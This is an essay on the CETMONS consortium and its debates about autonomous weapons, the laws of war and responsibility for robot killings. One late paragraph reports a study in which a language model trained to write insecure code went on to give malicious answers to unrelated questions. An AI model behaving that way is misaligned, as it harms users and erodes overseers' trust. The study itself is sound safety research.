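# CETMONS: a university consortium on the ethics and law of military robots, enhanced soldiers and cyber conflict

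## The consortium, its members and Braden Allenby's case for it

The Consortium for Emerging Technologies, Military Operations, and National Security (CETMONS) was a network of university ethics centers, engineers, lawyers and military officers, mostly American, who studied the ethics and law of new weapons. Arizona State University ran it. Its founding chair was Braden Allenby, an environmental engineer who held the university's chair in engineering and ethics. The consortium began in 2009, when American crews near Las Vegas were already flying armed drones over Iraq. Over the next few years its members wrote about what might come next: robots that pick their own targets, soldiers with drugs or implants that raise their abilities, and attacks through computer networks. Members wrote most of this work individually or in groups of two or three. A consortium working group wrote a smaller part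 under its own name, most notably a 2011 paper on autonomous weapons.

### Founders, members and military partners

Three ethics centers founded CETMONS: the Lincoln Center for Applied Ethics at Arizona State, the Inamori International Center for Ethics and Excellence at Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland, and the Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership at the US Naval Academy. Arizona State announced the consortium in October 2009 in *Organization analyzes how new war weapons will impact society*. Allenby was to chair it, and the Lincoln Center was to manage it. The announcement also listed the Mobile Robot Lab at the Georgia Institute of Technology as a partner, and included researchers from California Polytechnic State University, the Brookings Institution, the arms manufacturer General Dynamics and the Department of Defense on the team.

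The members divided themselves into ten "thrust groups". One covered the law and governance of military robots, another "enhanced warfighters", and another nonlethal weapons. Others covered genetic technologies and research on human subjects in the armed forces, and the effect of new military technology on relations between state and society. Each group was to build scenarios and case studies for its research and write grant proposals, which suggests that the consortium had little money of its own. Allenby and Joel Garreau, who held a chair in law, culture and values at Arizona State, would then try to identify the broader implications for national security. Representatives met at Case Western that October and planned to meet again in February.

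It is hard to tell how many of the ten groups became active. The one on autonomous robotics did, since eleven people signed as its members when Marchant, Allenby and colleagues published *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots* in 2011.

Patrick Lin, a Cal Poly philosopher whose group there had written a report on military robots for the US Navy in 2008, joined the consortium as an individual associate in 2009, while he was an ethics fellow at the Naval Academy. In April 2011 his group became an institutional member and Lin joined the executive board, which oversaw the consortium's research, teaching and policy work. In Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group's *Ethics Group Joins Military Technology Consortium* (2011), Lin said the collaboration had so far led to a forthcoming paper by the robotics group and a grant from the Greenwall Foundation, a private funder of bioethics, to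 study the enhancement of soldiers. By then the consortium also included researchers from Notre Dame, Rutgers, the Naval Postgraduate School and the Air Force Academy.

It also included senior people from General Dynamics, the Pentagon and the Navy's Office of Strategic Systems Programs, which looks after the missiles on American nuclear submarines. The 2011 paper had eleven authors, including two who taught ethics at the Naval Academy, a retired brigadier general and a serving Navy lawyer for arms control. These close ties were much of the consortium's purpose, because ethicists who want to influence a weapon before it exists need to know what the armed forces plan to buy and why, and officers are more likely to listen to people they have met, for example at the consortium's workshop in Monterey.

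Working closely with the military weakens the consortium's independence, or at least the appearance of it. Truthout's *The Three Laws of Pentagon Robotics* mocked the Pentagon for having "hired a bunch of philosophy professors" to explain how robots could kill ethically. The jibe is crude and was aimed at a different project, but the worry behind it also applies to CETMONS. People who work beside the buyer of a weapon may come to focus on how to field it well and stop asking whether to field it at all. The 2011 paper shows some sign of this. In it, Marchant and colleagues wrote flatly that "autonomous robots will ultimately be deployed in the conduct of warfare", which is what critics of such weapons were trying to prevent. But Marchant and colleagues also wanted an international debate before deployment and counted treaties among the options, which suggests they weren't simply promoting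 the Pentagon's plans.

### Activity up to 2015, and a fading without a date

Most dated records of the consortium's joint activity date from 2009 to 2013. Allenby and the Georgia Tech roboticist Ronald Arkin took part in Tufts University's *The Science, Technology, and Ethics of National Security* (2012), a one-day symposium with panels on robotics, neuroscience and cyber systems. Its program contains Allenby's fullest statement of why the consortium existed. Arizona State University's *Rewriting the rules of war* (November 2012) still described him as the consortium's chair.

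Later evidence of CETMONS is sparse. Allenby listed himself as its "Founding Chair" on the title slide of a talk in May 2013, but for a similar talk in May 2014 he named another of his centers and left the consortium out. That omission alone would prove little, but his later work was also tied to other organizations. His 2016 book *Future Conflict & Emerging Technologies* came out under a different Arizona State body, the Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes. According to his biography at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he also became co-chair of a Weaponized Narrative Initiative at the university's center on the future of war. That center dates from the 2014–2015 academic year, according to LittleSis' *Center on the Future of War, Arizona State University*. The Inamori Center, one of the consortium's three founders, now lists military ethics among its topics without mentioning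 CETMONS.

Nobody seems to have announced the consortium's end. Arizona State University's *What you need to know about this age of civilizational conflict* (November 2022) still referred to Allenby's "leading role" in it. Most likely, joint work declined around 2013 to 2015 and the name then appeared mainly in Allenby's biography.

Allenby edited *The Applied Ethics of Emerging Military and Security Technologies* (Ashgate, 2015), a reader for students. According to the contents list at the bookseller Kriso, consortium members wrote or co-wrote eight of the 25 chapters: the 2011 joint paper, two pieces by Allenby, and one or more each by Arkin, Lin, the lawyer Gary Marchant, the Naval Academy philosopher George Lucas and Maxwell Mehlman of Case Western. The other seventeen include Human Rights Watch's case against "killer robots", a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross,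 a US Justice Department paper on the killing of an American al-Qaeda leader, and long extracts from *Unrestricted Warfare*, a 1999 book by two Chinese colonels. Allenby said in ASU News' *Wrestling with the ethical implications of unleashing powerful new technologies* (2016) that he wanted "various and sometimes conflicting perspectives".

### Why Allenby thought someone should look early

Allenby's case for the consortium starts from the claim that technology adopted by armed forces for a mission later spreads into civilian life. In 2009 his usual example was the insect-sized robot, which can spy and perhaps kill. He argued that privacy would suffer "when that technology flows back into civic society, which it will." In the statement for Tufts he added two more examples. A helmet that lets soldiers communicate by thought could become a thought detector in civilian hands, and enhancements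 for soldiers could become radical life extension for a chosen few.

He went on to argue that such technologies unsettle large institutions as well as battlefields. He included the nation-state, the idea of war as a public rather than private activity, and the armed forces, whose culture of obedience has to make room for people skilled in gaming or hacking.

The next step in Allenby's argument gave officers a reason to care. If the public first encounters a technology as a threat to its privacy, it may turn against that technology, and the military may then lose a tool it needs. Allenby made this point in the 2009 announcement and repeated it at Tufts, where he warned of "cultural backlashes" that could damage missions in the short term and security in the long term. On this argument, the military will not foresee such a backlash on its own because it studies what a technology does in combat,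 so outsiders have to start studying its other effects before it is in use.

The first step holds up well for drones. The current users Watkin (2025) lists in *Drone Warfare* range from regular armies to organized resistance groups and other non-state actors. The step has not held up for the telepathic helmet, and Allenby's 2009 remark that "we may be on the verge" of 120-year lives now looks premature. Allenby (2014) recognized the problem in *Dual Use Dilemmas in Emerging Technology Assessment*, a set of slides in which he complained that debate treats hypothetical technologies as real and that people know little about how likely the various scenarios are. The same slides also undercut the idea of a one-way flow, since he wrote that militaries were turning into "takers of advanced commercial technologies". If that is right, studying military projects early will miss much of what matters,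 because the technology will have started as a commercial product.

The backlash step has less support. The closest CETMONS authors came to an example was the controversy over drones, which Marchant and colleagues cited as a reason to address concerns about the next generation of weapons in advance. Allenby mostly treated public resistance as harmful to the mission, but it could equally be called the ordinary way a democracy refuses a weapon. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *robots ethics war* (2010) comes closer to this view, arguing that society can influence military programs, through protest among other things, so the military ought to attend to its worries. Both views recommend early study, but they lead to different conclusions if the study finds that the public is right to object.

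### Three levels of technology

The argument draws on a scheme that Allenby worked out with Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy at Arizona State, in their book *The techno-human condition* (2011). *We've made a world we cannot control* (Allenby and Sarewitz, 2011), published soon after the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant, gave a short version and applied the scheme to a reactor. At Level I, the reactor is a machine that delivers electricity reliably. At Level II, it is part of a network, because it feeds a grid that factories, transport and communications depend on. At Level III, human, built and natural systems mix in ways that no one can fully understand, and the reactor interacts with the movement of tectonic plates, the fear of climate change and the demand for higher living standards.

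Vaccines show why the distinction is useful. At Level I, a vaccine changes a child's immune system, and the child can expect to reach old age. It works, and anyone who denies this is wrong. But mass vaccination depends on institutions and changes what a society expects about survival (roughly Level II), and it adds to regional and global population pressures (Level III). These effects are not an argument against vaccinating a child, but knowing that a vaccine works tells us very little about what it will do to the world. Allenby and Sarewitz thought that people confuse these two questions in public quarrels over technology, with enthusiasts arguing from Level I, pessimists arguing from Level III, and each side thinking it has refuted the other.

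The same analysis can be applied to a combat robot. At Level I it takes a soldier out of the line of fire, and Marchant and colleagues list fewer casualties among the military's main motives for buying robots. At higher levels, robots could let a country whose voters will not accept dead soldiers keep using force abroad when it might otherwise have to stay at home. In *Emerging Technologies and the Laws of War* (2013), another set of slides, Allenby put this first among the forces that drive military technology: "Project power, but with no casualties". Whether that is good depends on what the country does with its power. The 2010 Stanford piece raised the possibility that robots which save lives in each battle could defeat their own purpose by making war more likely.

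Allenby's most detailed worked case is the cyborg insect, a living insect with electronics that let an operator steer it and listen in. He set it out as a table in the 2014 slides:

| Level | What the insect is for, or does | Allenby's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| I: military effectiveness | Less harm to bystanders and more efficient operations against insurgents | Goal and technology match, so adopt it |
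| II: use in civil society | Protection from terrorists, then by "mission creep" from criminals; private surveillance | Use it, though it may not reach the goal alone |
| III: long-term social effects | Less privacy, more power for firms rich in technology, perhaps a "soft" or "hard" totalitarian state | May conflict fundamentally with Level I |

Allenby argued that buyers decide at Level I, while everyone else has to live with the other two levels. The table is good, but it also shows how loose the scheme is, since Level III meant earth systems in 2011 and means privacy and politics here. The term could fairly be described as just a label for whatever is too big and too late to plan for.

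If, as Allenby and Sarewitz insisted, nobody can fathom Level III effects, it is unclear what studying them early can achieve. They proposed to give up forecasting and adjust instead, by imagining many futures, bringing in people with different views of the world, and continuing to learn as the technology comes into use, much as the crew of an aircraft carrier learns. In his 2014 slides, Allenby likewise asked for better ways of "evaluating, monitoring, learning". This is a sensible reply, but it supports only keeping watch over a technology for decades, which is a weaker conclusion than the one he began with. That work is a job for a permanent institution with a budget, and a network of professors who must apply for grants is poorly placed to do it. The approach also doesn't help anyone choose when the levels conflict. The book's reviewer in Times Higher Education complained that Allenby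 and Sarewitz lacked "a clear sense of strategic objectives" and never said what future they wanted.

### Are the laws of war obsolete?

Allenby made his boldest claim when he applied these ideas to law, and following it requires a few terms. The law of armed conflict, also called the laws of war or international humanitarian law, is the body of international rules on conduct in war. Its rule of distinction, which CETMONS papers often call "discrimination", requires fighters to direct attacks at military targets and never at civilians or surrendering soldiers. Its rule of proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Just-war theory is the moral theory behind much of this law. One part, *jus ad bellum*, concerns when a state may justly go to war, and another, *jus in bello*, concerns how it may fight.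 Allenby uses "laws of war" for both the law and the moral theory, so it is sometimes hard to tell which he thinks is failing.

Allenby set out the claim in November 2012 with Carolyn Mattick, an engineering doctoral student, in a *Slate* article that Gulf News reprinted as *Modern wars don't play by the old rules*. They argued that the existing rules assume that states fight wars, that battlefields have a definite location, that combatants look different from civilians and that war is distinct from peace. Terrorist networks, cyber attacks and drones strain each of these assumptions. An American drone may belong to the armed forces, which follow the laws of war and strict rules of engagement, or to an intelligence agency, which works to other standards. Private contractors may be involved in either case. Allenby and Mattick also asked whether a state that hides dormant malicious code in another's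 networks has attacked it. They argued that new treaties on single technologies would only patch "an already obsolete international regime".

That last phrase is stronger than the rest of the article, in which Allenby and Mattick also conceded that the old law still fits wars between states. Allenby soon moved toward the milder position, and in slides from May 2013 he described the laws of war as "not entirely obsolete" but "partial and incomplete". He wrote about the moral side in "The Implications of Emerging Technologies for Just War Theory", in *Public Affairs Quarterly*, and returned to the legal side in "Are new technologies undermining the laws of war?", in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2014). There he asked for a deliberate international reconsideration of the laws, involving many cultures.

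Most lawyers in the field would answer that the central rules never depended on particular machines. Distinction and proportionality apply to a drone as they do to a cannon. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check every new weapon against existing law, and Allenby's own 2015 volume includes a chapter on how to carry out such reviews. Rules that name a device are more likely to become outdated. In 1899 a number of states renounced projectiles whose purpose was to spread poison gas, but in 1915 the German army released its gas at Ypres from cylinders, which that wording did not cover. Nuclear weapons tested the general rules most severely. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that the law of armed conflict, much of which is older than nuclear weapons, governs them. But the court could not decide the most important question, whether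 a state might lawfully use one when its survival was at stake.

*Technological change and the evolution of the law of war* (2016), an essay in the journal of the Red Cross, also argues that people who ask whether the law can cope with new technology seldom study how it coped before. The essay cites Allenby and Mattick alongside a 2002 memorandum to President George W. Bush from his counsel, Alberto Gonzales, who argued that the war on terrorism had made the Geneva limits on questioning prisoners obsolete. Allenby and Mattick had very different aims from Gonzales, but the pairing shows a danger in calling a rule obsolete, because a government that wants to be free of the rule will welcome hearing this from ethicists.

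Allenby and Mattick also overstated one point when they wrote that the laws of war "say nothing" about how to respond to attacks by terrorist networks. All four Geneva Conventions of 1949 share an article on conflicts with armed groups that are not states, and in 2006 the US Supreme Court applied it to the fight against al-Qaeda.

The claim is strongest on categories, and on some odd results when soldiers do police work. In Allenby's neatest example, the rule of distinction forbids a soldier to aim even a nonlethal weapon at civilians, although the law accepts that some civilians may die as a side effect of a lawful attack. Lawyers can reply that soldiers who keep order act under policing rules, which allow measured force against a crowd. That helps only if everyone can tell which job the soldiers are doing, and in a counterinsurgency they often can't. Watkin, a lawyer writing more than a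 decade later, gave Allenby some support by arguing that the rules for drones in air warfare still rest largely on early twentieth-century concepts and need to deal with resistance movements and other fighters who do not qualify as lawful combatants. These points support repairing particular parts of the law, but they fall well short of showing that the law as a whole has collapsed.

Allenby, by contrast, widened the claim. By 2014 he was quoting *Unrestricted Warfare* on conflict by "all means", military and nonmilitary, lethal and nonlethal. He later called this "civilizational conflict", a phrase in the subtitle of his article *The paradox of dominance*. The description fits much of what states now do to one another short of open war. It is a less promising basis for new law, because a definition of conflict that includes finance, propaganda and trade would let a state call almost anything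 an attack.

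## Can a robot be made to fight lawfully, and who answers if it does not?

An engineer who builds an armed robot has to start from the existing laws of war, even if they are out of date, and ask whether a machine could follow them. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (2008), a report of about a hundred pages by Patrick Lin, the roboticist George Bekey and the philosopher Keith Abney, was the fullest early treatment of that question. They wrote it at Cal Poly, and the US Office of Naval Research funded the work. The report is dated 20 December 2008, and a blog post, Moral Machines' *Autonomous Military Robotics* (2009), announced it as just released on 1 February 2009, some eight months before Arizona State announced CETMONS. It is therefore not a consortium product, although Ronald Arkin, the Georgia Tech roboticist, discussed many of the issues with Lin, Bekey and Abney. The Ethics + Emerging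 Sciences Group also retained Peter Asaro, one of the critics the report tries to answer, as a consultant.

Lin and colleagues wrote that they wanted to guide research on military robots, not "encumber" it. They noted that a recent 25-year Pentagon plan for unmanned systems did not contain the word "ethics".

They define a robot as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts, where "thinks" means something more deliberative than a mechanical trigger. Autonomy is the capacity, once the machine is activated, to operate in the real world without external control for extended periods, "at least in some areas of operation". A remote-controlled toy car is not a robot under this definition because its operator makes every decision. A Predator drone is a robot because it can steer itself to a set of coordinates, even though a person in Nevada or Germany decides whether to release the missile.

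The Predator counts as a robot because of its navigation, although the controversy is about its missiles. The clause about areas of operation allows for this, since the Predator can fly autonomously but does not kill autonomously. Asking whether a weapon is autonomous therefore helps little unless the task is specified. The Navy's Phalanx gun finds, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles without waiting for approval, so it is autonomous at firing, though only as a ship's last defense. Lin and colleagues exclude landmines because a pressure switch does not think. That is sensible as a definition, but a mine kills with nobody watching, which is a large part of what people fear from robots.

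### Arkin's argument and its critics

Arkin was working on software to keep a robot's use of force within the laws of war, in a study for the US Army. Lin and colleagues adopted his main argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Soldiers commit war crimes partly because of fear, anger and stress.
2. Robots have no fear, anger or stress.
3. A robot does not have to be perfect. It only has to break the laws of war less often than human soldiers do.
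4. So armed robots could make war more lawful.

Marchant and colleagues later brought the argument into the consortium's joint work, taking a list of reasons from Arkin's 2009 book. They said only that robots "may be able to perform better than humans" in the future.

Lin and colleagues cite a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's Office in which about 10% of soldiers and Marines reported mistreating an Iraqi noncombatant when it wasn't necessary, and fewer than half said they would report a comrade for unethical behavior. But these figures don't show how much of the mistreatment came from fear or anger, and some of the worst crimes in war are policy. A robot's lack of fear and anger would not stop it from carrying out a criminal policy. Lin and colleagues reply that a robot with the laws of war built in would refuse an unlawful order, unlike soldiers, who learn to obey. But the authorities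 who give the orders also control the robot's program. A soldier can intervene without his superiors having planned for it, as the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson did at My Lai in 1968 when he landed between the troops and the villagers they were killing.

The claim about emotions is true but incomplete. Arkin adds that a robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target's identity is uncertain. He also thinks engineers can design robots to avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. This tendency may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

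But a robot that cannot panic must still distinguish combatants from civilians. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, wrote in 2008 that "no computational system can discriminate between combatants and innocents" at close quarters. He gave the example of a child who points an ice cream cone at a patrol robot. Lin and colleagues respond with the example of a girl who chases a ball toward a robot in a building known to hold terrorists. They say a frightened soldier might shoot her too, and the robot would be less likely to because it cannot panic. This assumes that panic is the likely cause of the mistake, but Sharkey's worry is that the robot would misread the cone as a weapon, which it could do without panicking.

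Proportionality is even harder for a robot to judge. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow doubted that machines could do so reliably "for the foreseeable future", because so much depends on context. Lin and colleagues at first find it "easy to imagine" that robots could match humans here, but only because they treat proportionality mostly as using no more force than the goal requires. In their example, an army may shell a hillside to dislodge the enemy but may not drop a nuclear weapon on it. The legal rule also requires weighing civilian deaths against military advantage, and the two have no common unit. Later in the report they ask whether an army may kill one high-ranking combatant at the cost of five civilians, or of $10 million in needless damage, and they concede that nobody has settled the numbers a robot might need. That question helps show why Sparrow seems right.

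It is reasonable not to require perfection of a robot, since no army meets that standard, but the robot ought to do better than a soldier who has the same sensors and software and keeps the decision to fire. Lin and colleagues compare it with an unaided soldier, which makes the test too easy, because an army that has this technology could also give it to a person. They argue that a human in the loop will soon "seriously degrade battle efficiency", but this mainly concerns winning. Averages are also a poor guide when every robot runs the same program, because all the robots may make the same mistake, whereas soldiers' mistakes vary.

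Asaro, like the Stanford piece of 2010, warned that robots could tempt leaders into more wars, an objection that would apply even if every battle became more lawful. Lin and colleagues answer that the conditions for a just war stay the same whatever the weapon, and that Asaro's reasoning would also condemn body armor and battlefield medicine. That works against a general ban on making war less burdensome, but it doesn't answer Asaro's prediction about how leaders will behave, which could be true of armor and even more true of robots. Marchant and colleagues, including Lin, took the prediction more seriously in 2011. They wrote that nobody has to make war as burdensome as possible, but that a lighter burden could weaken the search for peaceful alternatives, so someone should monitor the officials who decide.

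In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) later conceded that the ethical case for letting machines choose targets is stronger in certain restricted settings than critics had usually admitted, though he still thought that such killing might fail to respect the people killed.

### Rules, learning and the virtuous robot

Lin and colleagues took their account of how to program morality largely from the philosophers Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. In a top-down design, engineers choose an ethical theory or a code and turn it into rules that the robot applies. In a bottom-up design, the robot tries different actions, receives rewards for good ones and learns what to do, somewhat as a child does.

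Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, that a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm, shows the problems with governing robots by rules. A robot programmed with only this rule might stop a surgeon who is holding a knife over a wounded fighter, so it also needs information about medicine, intentions and exceptions. Asimov saw that a robot can also do harm unknowingly, and he tried adding the words "to its knowledge". But a criminal could then have one robot place dynamite, another attach a cord and a third light it, and all three would have kept the law. Military robots could not obey the First Law anyway, since their job may include killing people. Having a robot calculate consequences instead of following rules doesn't help much, because it would have to predict far more than it can compute in the time available.

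Learning has different weaknesses. It works best when there is one clear goal, but a soldier has several that conflict. In a new situation, the robot can rely only on its own past experience. A trained neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, also does not supply a reason for its choice, which is a problem for an officer who has to explain a death.

Lin and colleagues therefore prefer a hybrid, in which the robot has some fixed rules and learns the rest. They connect this with virtue ethics, the tradition from Aristotle in which a person's character comes before the question of which rule applies. They hope for a robot that is fierce to enemies, gentle to comrades and reliable in telling them apart. For the near term they settle for a "virtuous partial character" and would keep the robot out of situations its character does not fit.

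The hybrid approach handles the surgeon case better than the dynamite case. A robot could learn from many examples what surgery looks like. But in the dynamite case the robots lack information about one another, which good character cannot supply, so a human or machine has to see the whole plan.

The report's argument against duty-based ethics is weaker. Lin and colleagues say that "robot" comes from the Czech *robota*, meaning servitude or drudgery, and that a military robot would have a "slave morality" because others set its goals, though it may choose the means. For Immanuel Kant, the central philosopher of duty, a moral agent must be able to set its own ends. The robot can't, so on this view all questions about its ethics become questions about its commander's ethics. Lin and colleagues call this an "apparently conclusive" reason why duty-based ethics cannot be used.

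Those premises show only that the robot has no duties of its own. Its builders can still give it rules justified by duty-based ethics, such as never firing on a person who surrenders, and software needs no free will to follow a rule. The argument would also rule out virtue ethics, because Aristotle's virtuous person chooses good acts for their own sake, which a machine whose goals come from others cannot do. Lin and colleagues come close to admitting this when they say that such robots cannot bear responsibility under duty-based ethics or virtue ethics.

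They then recommend that engineers program in the laws of war and each mission's rules of engagement (a commander's orders on when to use force) as a "proxy" for full morality. This helps because the law already exists in writing and nobody has to settle which moral theory is true. But they had preferred virtue because no set of rules can tell an agent what to do in every case, and that applies to the laws of war too. The proxy works fairly well for the easier parts of the law, such as the flat prohibition on shooting prisoners, but not for proportionality, which requires the judgment that the virtuous robot was supposed to provide.

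Obedience raises a similar difficulty. In one of the report's cases, an officer orders an attack on a house that shelters insurgents, and the robot, whose sensors can see through walls, detects many children inside and refuses. Lin and colleagues leave open who should prevail. Elsewhere they say that a properly programmed robot "literally could not disobey orders intentionally". The two passages are consistent only if the robot is programmed to put the law above the officer's orders, in which case the officer has to accept the robot's assessment of the facts.

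### Programmer, commander or machine

Sparrow argued in 2007 that if a robot commits a war crime, there might be nobody who could fairly be blamed, a problem now called the responsibility gap. The programmer cannot foresee everything a learning machine will do, and may have warned the buyer of this. The commander may have given a lawful order without controlling how the machine carried it out. Punishing the machine would achieve nothing. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because in a just war someone must be answerable for the killing.

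Lin and colleagues again base their answer on the robot's servitude. They argue that a robot that can't choose its own goals is a tool, and people are responsible for the tools they choose, so the commander who deployed it is to blame. If the cause was bad programming or a manufacturing fault that the commander did not know about, the programmer or manufacturer is to blame instead. They say a robot's ability to learn doesn't change this, because it learns only better means to fixed ends and cannot overwrite the laws of war.

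This argument is too quick, since war crimes are mostly crimes of means. An officer who has prisoners shot to speed up an advance may have a lawful goal. A robot that learns means could learn criminal ones whenever its fixed rules fail to recognize the situation, and the commander may have had no way to know. Calling the robot a tool blames the commander without showing that he deserves it. Lin and colleagues seem less sure in a later chapter, where they list responsibility as "unclear", name candidates from the designers to the President, and concede that naming the commanding officer "may oversimplify matters". Hellström (2012) gave learning far more weight in *On the moral responsibility of military robots*, treating it as decisive for whether people should assign responsibility to the robot.

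Marchant and colleagues borrowed a test case from P. W. Singer's book *Wired for War*. A customer in a bar has the hiccups, and the bartender mimes a handgun to scare them away. An armed sentry robot classifies the gesture as a threat and shoots the bartender. Marchant and colleagues suggest that the writer of the software might be responsible. That may be so if the writer promised a machine that could understand gestures, but the better candidate is whoever put an armed sentry in a bar. Anyone could have predicted that people in bars wave their hands about, even if no one could have predicted this particular joke. Responsibility is harder to assign when a careful commander sends a well-tested robot on the task it was built for and it still kills the wrong person.

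The 2011 paper also considers the liability of civilians. A programmer who fails to program the robot to recognize a white flag, or to mark hospitals, schools and places of worship as protected, might have to answer for it long after the software is finished. Marchant and colleagues also cite a 1907 rule that an unanchored contact naval mine must become harmless within an hour after those who laid it lose control of it. The rule is a helpful precedent because it gives people a duty before anything goes wrong, so a court can ask whether they met it without reconstructing what the machine "decided".

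Ordinary liability law can also split the blame. Lin and colleagues imagine harm caused jointly by a poor recognition program, a bad camera and a weak battery, and note that a court can hold one party 10% responsible and another 90%. This works well for compensation, but a war crime requires a guilty person, and small shares of carelessness don't make anyone guilty of one. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) considered nearly the same parties (programmer, manufacturer, commander and robot) and found a lack of accountability. The 2008 report compares robots with corporations, which a judge once described as having "no soul to damn and no body to kick". Courts can at least fine a corporation, but punishing a robot, even physically, deters nobody.

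### Acceptable risk and the problem of testing

If blame after the event is so uncertain, the amount of risk an army may take beforehand matters more. Lin and colleagues ask whether the people at risk have consented, whether they know what they face, who they are, how serious the harm would be and how likely it is. Consent matters little here. Enemy soldiers have no right to know which weapons they will meet, and soldiers generally accept some danger from their own side's equipment. Civilians have not consented, but the laws of war don't require an army to ask them. Lin and colleagues suggest that explaining the danger to enemy civilians could look like terrorism.

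On the harm itself, they hold firmly that deployment is immoral unless robots pose no greater risk to civilians than human soldiers do. Arguably, the condition should be stricter. If the risks are merely equal, the army keeps its own soldiers safe, while civilians gain nothing and bear the uncertainty of a new weapon.

Lin and colleagues also argue that the risk should be judged by objective evidence. They reject relying on each soldier's good faith and doubt that the opinion of a "reasonable person" would be enough. Requiring objective evidence creates what they call the first-generation problem, because the best evidence about a robot's fatal mistakes comes from deaths it has already caused. They propose extended testing that starts in places without people and introduces contact with civilians only at the end. They think an army could deploy the robots once tests indicated that their mistakes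 were on average no worse than a typical soldier's.

But testing a robot on an empty range can't show whether it recognizes a civilian. In a later chapter, Lin and colleagues also accept that no test will catch every flaw in millions of lines of code. They were writing soon after a semi-autonomous cannon malfunctioned in South Africa in 2007, killing nine soldiers and wounding 14.

Lin and colleagues conclude that reliably telling combatants from civilians is one of the most urgent problems. They suggest interim limits, such as robots that target only weapons or other machines, robots that do not use lethal force, and "kill boxes", zones of heavy fighting that civilians have presumably left. A kill box mostly shifts the problem from the robot to whoever draws the zone, since the old, the sick and people who refuse to leave often stay behind. They saw no need to halt research in the meantime.

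Some of the technical pessimism is now out of date. In 2008 they expected machine learning to remain "quite rudimentary" for the immediate future and too weak to give a robot anything like a moral education. By 2026, widely used AI models can look at a photograph of a field hospital and explain why the person with the knife is not attacking the patient. The surgeon case is largely no longer a problem of general knowledge, but perception is still difficult when there is smoke in the air and an enemy is trying to fool the camera.

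The hybrid design has also been used in chatbots. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic generally favored good values and judgment over strict rules, but kept a short list of absolute prohibitions. Lin and colleagues had hoped that a virtuous character would give officers a machine with stable behavior. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, gives reason to doubt this. They trained a language model to write code with hidden security flaws, and it then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code. Retraining a robot for one narrow task might likewise change how it behaves elsewhere, so an army would have to test it again.

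Testing itself is now a subject of research. In 2024 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a program called ASIMOV to measure how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. Arizona State shares a DARPA contract on measuring ethical readiness. Such measurements could supply the objective evidence that Lin and colleagues wanted. They will be easiest to make where the right answer is known, as with a surrendering soldier. In the case of the commander and the five civilians, people would first have to agree on an answer.

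## How to govern autonomous weapons: the 2011 joint paper and the dispute over a ban

Governments have to decide which armed robots to permit and how to hold one another to that decision. The consortium's robotics group addressed both questions in its 2011 joint paper. Marchant and colleagues defined a lethal autonomous robot, or LAR, as a robotic weapon that can use lethal force "without human control or intervention". They then gave several cases that the definition fits poorly.

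### A weapon that is hard to define

It is unclear whether "smart" landmines and some gliding bombs are robots. The landmines lie inert until their sensors detect the right conditions, and then they may jump or explode. The bombs glide over a battlefield until they find an enemy target, and avoid hitting cars, buses and homes. A swarm of robotic insects is even harder to classify, because each insect may be too simple to count as a robot while the swarm as a whole behaves intelligently.

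The most useful case is Aegis, the computer system that controls the weapons on many American warships, which has four settings. In "semiautomatic", people decide when to fire. In "automatic special", people set the priorities and the system works out how to carry them out. In "automatic", people stay in the loop but the system works without their input. In "casualty", the system does whatever it calculates is necessary to save the ship. The same ship may therefore be a LAR or not, depending on the setting.

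Marchant and colleagues concluded that a lethal autonomous robot is in important ways "more of a cultural construct than a technology", and that what matters is how people intend to use it. Rules aimed at a technology may therefore be ineffective, because engineers will keep improving the sensors, software and vehicles for other uses, such as carrying cargo without a driver, and an army can add a gun later.

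They are right about the hardware, but this is less of an obstacle to a treaty than it seems, because treaties often define what they ban by its purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins only in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. A 1995 protocol on blinding lasers covers only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. A treaty on robots could likewise ban a way of operating a weapon without banning the ship.

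Checking compliance is the bigger difficulty. Elsewhere in the paper, Marchant and colleagues wrote that restrictions based on quantity or intended use are "exceptionally difficult to verify" without intrusive inspections, but they did not connect this with their account of LARs. An inspector can count missiles, but a navy can change a software setting after the inspector leaves. A rule about hardware would be easier to check, but the rule needs to cover use, which is very hard to check. This is a better reason to doubt a ban than any the paper gives explicitly.

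### What a treaty could restrict

In 2011 no treaty dealt specifically with armed robots, but the general principles of the law of armed conflict applied to them. These include distinction and proportionality, a ban on weapons that cause superfluous injury, a requirement to use no more force than is militarily necessary, and the liability of commanders for crimes they should have foreseen. Marchant and colleagues thought the principles were too ambiguous, and their legal force too uncertain, to constrain LARs adequately. The point about legal force is overstated, since distinction and proportionality bind every state as customary law. The point about ambiguity is stronger. In the 1990s the Red Cross tried to define "superfluous injury" with numerical tests, one of which would have excluded weapons that kill more than 25% of their victims in the field or more than 5% in hospital. The United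 States and most other governments rejected the tests.

Marchant and colleagues then reviewed existing arms control agreements to see what a treaty on LARs might restrict, and listed acquisition, research and development, testing, deployment, transfer and use. A treaty can restrict some of these without restricting the others. The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. A 2002 agreement required the United States and Russia to cut their deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each. The laser protocol bans using and trading the lasers but lets states develop and stockpile them. A call for a "ban" on autonomous weapons might refer to any of these activities, and a government that would never give up research might still agree not to use robots to find and attack people.

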